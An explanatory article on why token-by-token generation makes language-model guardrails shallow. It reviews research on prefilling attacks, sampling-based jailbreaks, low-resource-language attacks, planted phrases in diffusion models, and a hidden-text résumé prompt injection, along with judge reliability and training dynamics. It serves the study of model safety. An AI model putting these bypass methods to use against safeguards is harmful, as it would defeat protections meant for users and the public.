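# How token-by-token generation lets prompts bypass the guardrails of language models

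## How does a language model write an answer, and what are its guardrails?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers train the models to decline certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, and often add separate filters. Testers and abusers still keep finding inputs, usually called jailbreaks, that get a model to give the forbidden answer. Jailbreaks work largely because a model writes its answer one small piece at a time, with each piece depending on all the text before it, and because its training to refuse covers only part of the text it can read and continue.

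### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

The small pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each has a number in a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, called the context, the network computes one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called temperature. In an invented example, a model with a vocabulary of four tokens is about to begin its reply to a harmful request. With T = 1, the four exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 65.7, so the first token has a probability of 54.6 / 65.7, or about 0.83.

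| Candidate first token | Logit | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 4 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Sorry | 2 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Here | 1 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Sure | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Suppose "I" and "Sorry" begin refusals and the other two tokens begin compliant answers. Doubling the temperature then raises the chance of a compliant opening from about 6% to about 21%, although the network and its logits are unchanged.

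The software running the model draws one token at random from this distribution. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of drawing the most likely token approaches 1. Two other settings exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. A top-p of 0.9 would remove "Here" and "Sure" from the example at temperature 1, since the other two tokens already add up to 0.94. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) ran two of its three test models at ordinary settings of temperature 0.8, top-k 40 and top-p 0.9. The temperature was the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. At such settings, the same question can get different answers when asked twice.

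The drawn token joins the context, and the network computes a fresh distribution for the next position. This goes on until the model produces a token that marks the end. Writing one token at a time in this way is autoregressive generation. For a prompt x and an answer y made of n tokens, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

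If three successive tokens have probabilities 0.83, 0.9 and 0.95, the probability of all three together is their product, about 0.71. Each probability depends on the prompt and on every earlier token in the answer. The calculation is the same whether the model or someone else wrote those earlier tokens.

### One sequence for every speaker

A language model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, even though the chat window shows separate messages. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to the company's widely used software library for running models, explains that a chat model continues this sequence just as a model without chat training would. A chat template turns the conversation into the sequence. It joins the messages end to end, starting with the system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever built the application), and adds special marker tokens to show where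 each message starts and who is speaking. The markers differ from model to model. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were both trained from the same original network, but Mistral-7B-Instruct puts each user message between an opening and a closing marker, while Zephyr-7B puts a marker naming the speaker before every message. The template usually ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The guide warns that without this marker, a model may continue writing the user's message.

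In the format OpenAI (2025) documents for its gpt-oss models, a user's message starts with token 200006 and the word "user". Token 200008 separates this header from the question, and token 200007 closes the message. The opening token then appears again with the word "assistant", and the model writes from there. OpenAI also ranks whose instructions take priority when they conflict: system first, then developer, user, assistant, and tool output. But the network has no separate channel for trusted text. It processes everyone's tokens in the same way, so it follows the ranking only to the extent that training has taught it to.

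### From text predictor to assistant

Developers first train the network to predict the next token. They run a huge body of text through it and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The result is a base model, which can continue a recipe, a court judgment or an extremist pamphlet, but which developers have not yet trained to answer questions or to decline them.

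Developers then do supervised fine-tuning, which continues the same kind of training on example conversations with good replies, including refusals. Preference training comes after that and has two common forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second model and directly raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Safety training is the part of this work that teaches a model to decline harmful requests.

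Safety training has a large effect on how models answer plain requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared two small safety-trained models with their base versions on a set of harmful instructions. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, and the safety-trained version gave none. For Gemma-7B, the figures were 85.4% and 2.1%. They argue that the training works mainly on the first few tokens of an answer, which they call shallow safety alignment.

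Safety training also may not cover everything a model writes. OpenAI's gpt-oss writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. OpenAI warns that this reasoning was not trained to the same safety standard as the answer, and tells developers not to show it to their users.

### Guardrails, jailbreaks and prompt injection

A guardrail is any measure meant to stop harmful output. Safety training builds one into the model's weights. Others, mainly classifiers, sit around the model. Classifiers are separate models or probes that label a prompt or an answer as harmful or harmless. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes a model with both a cybersecurity and a biology classifier. When one of these blocks a request, the software that called the model receives the status code "refusal" and a note of the policy area. A trained refusal has no such status. It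 is ordinary text, sampled token by token, and different draws might have produced a different answer.

A jailbreak is an input, usually written by the user, that gets a model to produce what its guardrails are meant to prevent. In prompt injection, the hostile text comes from a third party, and the user is often the victim. (Some writers also use the term when a user overrides the application developer's instructions.) For example, a job applicant might hide white-on-white text in a résumé, telling the employer's model to rate the candidate highly. This works because the résumé is part of the same token sequence as the employer's instructions. Prompt injection can succeed without producing anything forbidden, since models aren't trained to refuse to praise a job candidate. A single attack can combine the two if the planted text also gets the model to produce something it would otherwise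 refuse.

### What the attacker can reach

How hard it is to jailbreak a model depends heavily on the attacker's access. Someone with only a chat window controls just the user's messages, and the provider's filters stay in place.

Some programming interfaces also let the caller write the first tokens of the model's answer, and the model continues from there. This is called prefilling. One legitimate use, described by Hugging Face, is to start a reply with the first characters of a data record, so that the model completes the record without adding chat around it. In 2024 Qi and colleagues pointed out that Anthropic offered prefilling for Claude and that attackers could exploit it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, does not support prefilling, and Claude Fable 5 returns an error when a caller tries it. Opus 4.7 and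 4.8 also reject any temperature, top-k or top-p other than the default.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, without a provider in between. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) observe that a local user can disable external filters, which leaves the trained-in refusals as the main protection, and can also write the start of the model's answer, known as prefilling. The user can retrain the weights too. A success rate measured by prefilling an open model is therefore weak evidence about a filtered service that accepts only chat messages.

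### Counting successes

Researchers compare attacks by attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which the attack obtains a harmful answer. A judge, nearly always another program, decides which answers count as harmful. The requests come from a benchmark. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) introduced a common one, HEx-PHI, and *DataShield* (2026), a study of risky training data, still used it. HEx-PHI contains 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories taken from the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI. The categories range from malware and physical harm to political campaigning.

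GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 (the model declines) to 5 (the model fully complies), using the policy, the instruction and a scoring guide. Only a 5 counts as harmful. Qi and colleagues use the same procedure and call the share of harmful answers the harmfulness rate when there is no attack and the attack success rate when there is one.

The HEx-PHI paper compares its judge's scores with human scores on 400 answers. Agreement on the five-point scale was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.54 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa rose to 0.79 when the scale was reduced to harmful or harmless with a cutoff at 3. This is reassuring about the judge in general, but less so about the headline number, which uses a cutoff at 5.

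They also ran several scorers over the same outputs, and the results differed widely. The outputs came from GPT-3.5 Turbo after the team had used 100 harmful examples to undo its safety training. The GPT-4 judge rated 91.8% of the answers harmful, and a search for stock refusal phrases gave 90.9%. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 10.3%. Perspective flagged only 1.8%, but it checks for toxic language, and instructions for a crime can be polite.

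The close match between the first two figures is partly luck. Keyword matching counts any answer without a listed phrase as a success. In one of the paper's examples, a model was asked for an article linking vaccines to autism and wrote one explaining that the evidence shows no link, but keyword matching scored it as harmful. Another answer gave real smuggling advice but was scored as not harmful because it contained the word "illegal".

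On some attacks the two methods give very different results. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and tried them on three small open models. Keyword matching counted 144 of 150 cases as successes (96.0%). A model applying a rubric, which covers whether the answer is specific and convincing as well as whether it refuses, counted 4 (2.7%). The researchers read the final answers from one of the three tested models and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English.

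A judge that is only slightly too lenient can also distort results. In an invented example, an attack truly succeeds on 5% of requests, and the judge recognises 90% of the real successes but also counts 10% of the failures as successes. The measured rate is then 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 14%, nearly three times the true rate. If the attack truly succeeded on 60% of requests, the measured rate would be 58%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) analyses this kind of bias. The bias is worst on the best-defended models, where most attacks fail.

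Judges differ in how often they count a failed attack as a success. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judges on answers that people had already labelled. On a set of 330 answers with no outright refusals, the best judge, which splits each request into weighted sub-questions, counted 3.9% of the failures as successes. Another, which asks a model for a single overall verdict, was right in only 64.7% of the cases it called successes. Some researchers therefore require judges to agree. Struppek and colleagues count a success only if two judges both rate the answer as strongly harmful. In *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks spread over several messages, the reported success rates fell when three judges had to agree, and fell most for the attacks whose own judges had been lenient.

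The number of attempts matters as much as the judge. Most studies count a request as broken if any attempt succeeds. If each try has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, so a 1% chance per try becomes about 60% after 90 tries. Nguyen and colleagues tested this without a jailbreak by giving Llama 2-7B 50 harmful requests in their original wording, 100 times each, at the default temperature. By the stricter rubric, the model gave at least one harmful answer to half of the requests.

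## Does writing one token at a time make a model easier to bypass?

A language model learns from its training text that most passages continue as they began. For example, answers that open with an apology are usually refusals, while those that open with the first item of a list usually aren't. The first token of an answer therefore influences the model's prediction of every token after it. Starting with "Sorry" makes a refusal more likely and starting with "Here" makes one less likely, even if the model had given that first token a low probability.

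Ordinary decoding also can't delete a token, so a model that has written a bad first sentence can only add to it. However, some software generates several complete answers and discards all but one.

### How much an opening can matter

Suppose, in an invented example, that a safety-trained model receives a harmful request and that every answer opens in one of two ways, as a refusal or as compliance. The refusal opening has a probability of 0.99. Harmful content follows 1% of refusal openings and 90% of compliant ones. The total is

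P(harm) = P(refusal opening) × P(harm | refusal opening) + P(compliant opening) × P(harm | compliant opening)

which comes to 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.0189, or about 1.9%. Now a crafted prompt lifts the probability of a compliant opening to 0.5 and changes nothing else. The total becomes 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.455, so harm rises to about 45%. Neither conditional probability has moved. The model is exactly as likely as before to stick to a refusal, and exactly as likely to follow through on a compliant start.

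The last column below adds a second model, which abandons nine out of ten compliant openings before any harm is done.

| How the answer starts | Chance of a compliant opening | Harm if 90% of compliant openings end in harm | Harm if 10% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.01 | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Crafted prompt | 0.50 | 45.5% | 5.5% |
| Attacker writes the opening | 1.00 | 90% | 10% |

The two models give nearly the same results on plain requests, so a benchmark made up of those would hardly distinguish them, but under attack their results differ by a factor of eight or nine. The example simplifies real attacks, in which the crafted prompt stays in the context for the whole answer and so probably shifts the conditional probabilities as well.

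The 1% and 90% figures are made up, but *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) measured something similar in four open reasoning models. These models write a chain of thought before the answer, so the opening that matters is the first sentence of the reasoning. For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, the researchers generated five chains of thought and then five answers from each chain. A program scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). In all four models, the scores for a prompt varied much less when the chain of thought was held fixed. How far a model complied therefore depended on the reasoning it had written as well as on the prompt.

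They then took prompts on which different chains led to different outcomes, cut the chains off after each sentence, and had the model write the rest ten times from each cut. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1, the outcome often settled after a single sentence. For one request about identity theft, fifteen continuations from one opening sentence had an average compliance score of 0.98, while fifteen from another averaged 0.00. The two sentences restate the request in nearly the same words and differ mainly in who is asking. When the researchers gave the same two sentences to another model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the scores were 1.00 and 0.13.

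Because the team chose prompts with divergent outcomes, these figures show how strongly an opening can steer an answer but are weak evidence of how often it does. The pattern also doesn't hold for every model. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason about safety policies, and its outcome settled more gradually as it reasoned.

### Autoregressive consistency

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give this tendency a name and a formal definition. Autoregressive consistency is the tendency of next-token prediction to carry on in the direction the text has already taken. A base model has it on a set of texts if, for every text x in the set and every ε > 0, there is a position t_c such that

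p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) > 1 − ε for all t > t_c

If ε is 0.01, then past some point in the text, the model gives each actual next token a probability above 99%. Computer code comes close to this, since a long enough stretch of a program often leaves only one sensible way to continue. The definition lets t_c differ from text to text, and any finite text would satisfy it if t_c lay beyond the last token. The interesting claim is that t_c is small, so a few tokens are enough to determine the rest.

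To check this, Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, and recorded the probability that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each next token in both answers. For both kinds of answer, the average probability rose sharply after the first few tokens, then levelled off well above its starting value. Because these are base models, the result shows that the tendency is present before any safety training. They use it to explain why safety training changes mainly the first few tokens, and to predict that a model will also continue harmful text inserted later in an answer.

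The measured effect is much weaker than the one in the definition. The probabilities level off at around 0.5, far below 1, and the researchers call the result a "soft empirical analogue" of their assumption. They argue that 0.5 is already high for ordinary prose, where many wordings would do equally well. That is fair, but at 0.5 per token a model would reproduce a particular run of 20 tokens only about once in a million tries. It would nearly always write something else, and next-token probabilities alone aren't enough to tell whether that text would be equally harmful. Almost any kind of text gets easier to predict as the model sees more of it. The measurement shows that this holds for harmful answers too, as the argument requires, but experiments that change the opening and observe what follows give stronger evidence that openings affect outcomes.

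### Models that don't write from left to right

If writing in order made models easier to bypass, a model that wrote in another order should be harder to bypass. Diffusion language models allow a partial test because they can produce the last word of an answer before the first. They start with an answer made entirely of blanks, called masks, and fill it in through a process called denoising. At each step, the network predicts a token for every blank at once, using any text before or after it. The software keeps some of these predictions, usually the most confident ones, and turns the others back into blanks to be predicted again.

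In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. They tracked when and where "sorry" and "can't", two words typical of refusals, each most often became the model's leading candidate. This happened within the first 8% of the denoising steps and the first 2% to 8% of the positions in the answer. Refusals therefore form early in these models too, although nothing forces them to fill in the beginning first.

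An ordinary language model writes an answer from start to finish, but a diffusion model can write later parts before earlier ones. Wang and Shi's team used this to test separately the effects of when a phrase is written and where it appears. Before the first step, they planted a short compliant or refusing phrase at different places in a 128-token answer, then let the model fill in the rest. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

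| Model and planted phrase | Nothing planted | At the start | A quarter of the way in | Three quarters in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained LLaDA, compliant phrase | 1.3% | 93.9% | 51.1% | 29.7% |
| Safety-trained Dream, compliant phrase | 1.9% | 74.1% | 20.5% | 5.1% |
| Base LLaDA, refusing phrase | 86.3% | 7.7% | 35.1% | 41.9% |
| Base Dream, refusing phrase | 66.5% | 10.9% | 35.8% | 60.4% |

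At least in LLaDA, a phrase planted before the model starts writing can steer the answer even when it sits late in the text. In one example, the safety-trained model begins with a refusal, reaches the planted phrase and then complies, much as an ordinary model might. But position still matters a good deal. In Dream, a phrase planted three quarters of the way through has little effect in either direction.

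Diffusion models don't write from left to right, but they keep much of the same weakness, apparently because they too commit to tokens they have already chosen. In the standard procedure, the software never changes a token it has kept, and all later predictions depend on that token. Li, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *DiffuGuard*, call this denoising-path dependence. When they forced LLaDA to begin its answers to plain harmful requests with a compliant phrase, the attack success rate rose by 76.9 percentage points. They also forced a refusing word into the first position at different moments in a 64-step run, while the model was answering jailbreak prompts. The earlier they did this, the more it helped the model resist the attack.

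Diffusion models may still have some advantage, because a predicted token can change until it is finalized. In *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) saw compliant fragments appear in the early steps and later give way to a refusal. They tested the diffusion model LLaDA-1.5 with an attack that uses a model's internal calculations to search for a string of tokens that bypasses its guardrails. The attack succeeded on 16% of requests, compared with about 50% for Llama-3-8B.

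This comparison can't show that writing order helps, because the team made the diffusion model fill in its blanks strictly from left to right, the same order Llama writes in. The Llama figure also comes from another paper, and differences in training, or in how well the attack suits each kind of model, could account for the gap. He and colleagues also found that prompt-only attacks worked less well on diffusion models than on OpenAI's GPT-4o, but those models differ in far more than writing order. Prompts that embed the request in a larger task still worked well on the diffusion models.

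Predictions can also change for the worse. Wang and colleagues examined LLaDA's unsafe answers and found that in 98% of them, a refusal token had at some point been the leading candidate near the start of the answer. The model committed to such a token in only 4.1% of unsafe answers, compared with 98% of safe ones. The 98% figure for unsafe answers is less striking than it sounds, because one token at one of 16 positions was enough to count, and the equivalent list for Dream includes ordinary words such as "information" and "really". The signal's duration is more informative, since in LLaDA it lasted about 21 steps on average before commitment in safe answers and about 7 in unsafe ones.

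### Misjudging the request and failing to stop

Token-by-token writing can't be the whole reason crafted prompts work on language models, because crafted inputs also cause errors in systems that don't write anything. An image classifier labels a picture in a single calculation, with no earlier output to be consistent with. Researchers have known for more than a decade that changes too small for a person to notice can make it mislabel a picture with high confidence.

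A model can fail in two ways. It can misjudge a request, which means it does not respond to the request as harmful. It can also fail to stop, which means it continues a harmful answer even though it could recognise the answer as harmful. In the worked example, a prompt that misleads the model about the request lowers the 0.99 probability that the answer opens with a refusal. The 90% chance that harm follows a compliant opening measures the failure to stop.

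The network computes the probabilities for the first token before any of the answer exists, so a misjudgement at that point can't be caused by a tendency to stay consistent with earlier parts of the answer. Diffusion models have an equivalent stage, when the whole answer is still blank. In *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured the ratio between the probability of words typical of refusals and the probability of words typical of compliance at that stage. The ratio was 5 to 11 times higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones. A randomly chosen harmful request had a higher ratio than a randomly chosen harmless one 86% to 90% of the time, depending on the model.

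They then repeated the measurement under attack. One attack overwrites the model's predictions partway through the run, so the initial lean towards refusal was as clear as before, but the forced text overrode it. This is almost entirely a failure to stop. Two other attacks scatter fixed words among the blanks before the run begins. Under these, the lean disappeared, and harmful requests ranked above harmless ones only 15% to 49% of the time, which is worse than chance. Bach and colleagues describe this as hiding the request's intent. That description is debatable, because the planted words sit in the answer and could equally count as an early commitment that the attacker made on the model's behalf.

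Requests in an unfamiliar script are a clearer case of misjudging. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) tested ten models on harmful requests in Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters and numerals, without forcing how the replies began. The models could recover the meaning of most of the requests, but they rarely refused even those. Models that engaged more with harmless Arabizi also refused more of the harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.96, although ten models is a small sample.

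Most of those replies were also useless to an attacker. Of 12,000 answers, 548 were on topic and only 116, or 1.0%, contained specific harmful content. A missed refusal can lead to harm only if the model understands the request well enough to fulfil it.

Questioning models after they answer provides evidence that they can judge a harmful answer but fail to stop writing it. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) gave ten open models 1,085 harmful requests and wrote the opening of each answer themselves. Once the model had finished, they asked whether the answer was intended or an accident. Where the forced opening had changed whether the model refused, the models said the answer was intended 25.3% of the time on average. In the other cases they disowned it, mostly citing safety, but only after they had finished writing it.

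The question's wording invites the model to disown the answer, but that can't explain everything, since Qwen3-14B claimed about 87% of its ordinary answers and only 13% of the forced ones. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters showed little difference, or even the reverse. The result also doesn't mean that a model can tell how its answer came about. When Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim asked instead whether anyone had tampered with the answer, the three larger Qwen3 models nearly always said no, for forced and ordinary answers alike. Plausibly, the models were judging the text itself, and they do this better when a new question prompts them to than in the middle of an answer.

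The same gap appears in reasoning unrelated to safety. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and Kassner, 2025) tested models on thoughts that were rambling, irrelevant, aimed at a slightly different question, or wrong. The models could identify most of these thoughts as unhelpful, but when the researchers inserted them into the models' own reasoning, the models struggled to recover and often continued an irrelevant line of thought. Larger models were sometimes worse than smaller ones at recovering from short irrelevant thoughts, even when told to re-evaluate their reasoning.

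Token-by-token writing therefore helps to explain why models fail to stop, but does little to explain why they misjudge. It does make misjudgements more serious, because if a prompt misleads the model only at the opening, the tendency to continue can carry that error through the rest of the answer.

### Writing a correction

A model can't erase a token, but it can write "wait, that's wrong" after it. How likely it is to do so depends on its training, though even models without special training in reasoning sometimes do. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in models' working on problems such as those in MATH-500, a set of mathematics questions, and all the models corrected themselves at least some of the time. Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, which have no special training in reasoning, recovered about as often on MATH-500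 as QwQ 32B Preview, which does. Some models wrote that they wanted to double-check. Others found that the problem gave a different number and recalculated.

This result is compatible with what Yang and colleagues found, though the two sound like opposites. Models often recovered from planted errors, but the errors still meaningfully lowered the scores of every model except DeepSeek-R1. Recovery may also be easier in mathematics, because a planted error can contradict the problem, which is still in the context for the model to check. A harmful answer to a harmful request may contradict nothing in the context, in which case only the model's training makes it less likely to continue.

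Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, tested directly whether models recover from unsafe reasoning about harmful requests. They took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe of their models, placed them at the start of other models' reasoning, and let those models continue. They then repeated the test with reasoning from the safest model in the DeepSeek group. The table shows the share of 313 harmful requests that ended in a safe answer.

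| Model | Own reasoning | Start from the least safe model | Start from DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 1.5B (the least safe) | 14% | 13% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 7B | 36% | 21% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama 8B | 58% | 45% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 14B | 68% | 48% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B | 72% | 35% | 74% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 95% | 77% | 84% |

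We can roughly estimate how often the models recovered from an unsafe start if we assume that it never turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. On that assumption, the 32B model still reached a safe answer on about half of the requests it would otherwise have handled safely (35 out of 72), and Qwen3-4B did so on about four in five of its own. Both figures probably overstate recovery, because some of the borrowed passages may have been harmless and left nothing to correct. Larger size did not protect the 32B model, whose rate of safe answers fell more than any other model's.

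The start of a response can steer a model toward safety as well as harm. A safer start raised the weakest model's rate from 14% to 51%, which suggests that the tendency to continue doesn't favour harm in particular. All six models are open and of modest size, so these rates may not apply to the strongest current systems.

Training can also improve recovery. Peng and colleagues trained the Llama 8B and Qwen 14B models with reinforcement learning, starting some of the reasoning with a planted unsafe passage and basing the reward on the final answer. Both models still wrote one token at a time and couldn't delete anything, but after training they gave safe answers about 98% of the time from an unsafe start, up from 45% and 49% in the same set of tests.

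## Why does safety training change mainly the first few words?

Ordinary safety training mainly makes a model more likely to begin with a refusal. This is enough to make it safe on plain harmful requests, because a model that has begun a refusal usually finishes it. Changing the opening therefore leaves little for the usual training methods to correct in the rest of the answer. Peng and colleagues showed that training can teach a model to recover from an unsafe start, but ordinary safety training does little of this.

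### A few words can make a base model look safe

Most of the evidence comes from the comparison that Qi and colleagues made between the base and safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B.

The safety-trained versions begin most of their refusals with the same few phrases. On HEx-PHI, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable". The researchers then started the base models' answers with openings like these. The table shows the share of requests that still got a harmful answer.

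| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| I cannot | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| I apologize | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| I am unable | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| I cannot fulfill | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| I apologize, but I cannot | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Supplying a five-word opening lowered the base Gemma's score to 1.0%, below the 2.1% the safety-trained Gemma scored without one. A developer could therefore make a base model look safe by teaching it only how to begin its answers.

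### Measuring the change at each token

This shows that the shortcut would work, but not that real safety training takes it. To test that, Qi and colleagues compared the predictions of the base and safety-trained models at each position in an answer, using KL divergence. If the safety-trained model gives token v the probability P(v) and the base model gives it Q(v), the divergence at that position is

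D(P ‖ Q) = Σᵥ P(v) × log(P(v) / Q(v))

The KL divergence between two models' next-token predictions is zero when the predictions are the same. In an invented example with only two possible tokens, the safety-trained model starts with a refusal token 98% of the time and the base model 10% of the time. The divergence is 0.98 × log(0.98 / 0.10) + 0.02 × log(0.02 / 0.90), or about 2.16. After several harmful sentences, the safety-trained model might give the refusal token a probability of 10%, and the base model 5%. The divergence is then about 0.02, and both models would probably continue the harmful text.

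The safety-trained models rarely write harmful answers, so the team undid the safety training of a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo and used its harmful answers for the comparison. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Safety training had changed how the models begin a harmful answer far more than how they continue one.

KL divergence doesn't measure whether a difference makes a model safer. A more direct test is to prefill the start of a harmful answer. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, this raised the attack success rate from near zero to 42.1% after 5 harmful tokens, 51.5% after 10, 56.1% after 20 and 57.0% after 40. Five tokens therefore removed much of the protection, but even after 40 the model avoided a fully harmful answer to 43% of the requests.

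An attacker can also succeed without writing the opening, by sampling answers at various temperature, top-k and top-p settings. This had a success rate of 54.9% on the same requests. Qi and colleagues attribute the result to some answers, by chance, not starting with the usual refusal.

### What the training examples leave out

An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so one very unlikely token makes the whole answer very unlikely. Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 1. The model would never write that answer by itself, but anyone who could supply the first token would get the rest every time.

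Ordinary training data do little to prevent this. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates refusals written by people, and people don't naturally write refusals that start by helping. The examples therefore don't show the model what to do once it has started a harmful answer.

In RLHF, the model trains on answers it writes itself. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely begins by complying with a harmful request, so training rarely penalises what follows such an opening. If a model began by complying in one of every 10,000 answers, 100,000 practice answers would include only about ten such openings.

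Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, gives a mathematical version of this problem. Training follows the gradient, the change to the weights that would reduce harm fastest. Let hₜ be the expected harm given the first t tokens, averaged over the model's possible continuations. Young proves that position t contributes to the gradient only through the covariance between hₜ and the weight changes that would make the chosen token more likely. Training can therefore make a token less likely if it leads to more expected harm than the alternatives. If all the possible tokens at position t lead to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and that position adds nothing to the gradient.

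In the earlier worked example, expected harm is 1.9% before the model writes anything, 1% after a refusal opening, and 90% after a compliant one, so harm depends heavily on the opening. If the opening fully determined the outcome, later positions would contribute nothing to the gradient. Young concludes that standard training can't produce deep alignment, however well developers carry it out.

That conclusion is too strong for real models, because the opening rarely fully determines whether an answer is harmful. In the example, one in ten compliant openings leads to no harm, so the tokens after such an opening still affect the outcome. But only 1% of practice answers open that way, so training gets only a weak signal about those later tokens. Young covers such cases with an upper limit on the gradient at each position. The less a position influences harm, the lower the limit. To predict KL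 divergence from this limit, Young treats each position as if it had its own parameters. A real model uses the same weights at every position, so some of what it learns about openings could carry over to later text.

Preference data may add to the imbalance. Qi, Qiu and colleagues found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the signal that distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones is often mostly in the early tokens. Their finding concerns preference training in general, so the pattern may not be limited to safety.

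### Why later tokens get a weaker push

Even when a training example contains a complete refusal, most of its later tokens teach the model less than the first ones do. Supervised fine-tuning reduces a loss of −log p at each position, where p is the probability the model gives to the next token in the example. If z is that token's logit, the softmax formula at temperature 1 gives

−log p = −z + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

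Differentiating with respect to z gives −1 from the first term and p from the second, so the gradient is −(1 − p). Each training step therefore pushes the token's logit up in proportion to 1 − p. This factor is 0.99 for a token with a probability of 0.01, but about fifty times smaller, 0.02, for a token with a probability of 0.98, because the model already predicts it.

The table applies this to a short refusal, with invented probabilities for a base model.

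| Token | Probability before training | Push (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| cannot | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| fulfill | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| your | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| request | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The first three tokens receive 97% of the total push, an effect called gradient concentration. It also occurs outside supervised fine-tuning. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) derives the same factor for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the push is 1 − p times a score for how good the whole answer was compared with others.

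Lyu and colleagues extend the argument from a single logit to a whole training run. Their theorem covers supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and it makes four assumptions:

- The base model shows autoregressive consistency on refusals and harmful answers alike, so it gives each next token a probability above 1 − ε after some position t_c.
- Changes to the weights have a limited effect on late predictions. The logits' rate of change is at most C, and the second derivative of the predicted probabilities is at most B.
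- The size of the loss gradient never exceeds G.
- The learning rate η, which sets the size of each step, is small enough for the number of steps K:

η ≤ (√(ε + δ) − √ε) / (αKG)

Here α is the larger of C/√2 and √(B/2), and δ is the most change allowed at late positions. The theorem guarantees that training changes the model's predictions after t_c by at most δ.

The proof goes one training step at a time. When a model is nearly certain of the next token, small changes to its logits hardly affect its predictions. The model is nearly certain of late tokens, so they contribute little to the gradient, and the update hardly changes the predictions at those positions. The model therefore remains nearly certain there, and the same reasoning applies to the next step with a slightly larger ε.

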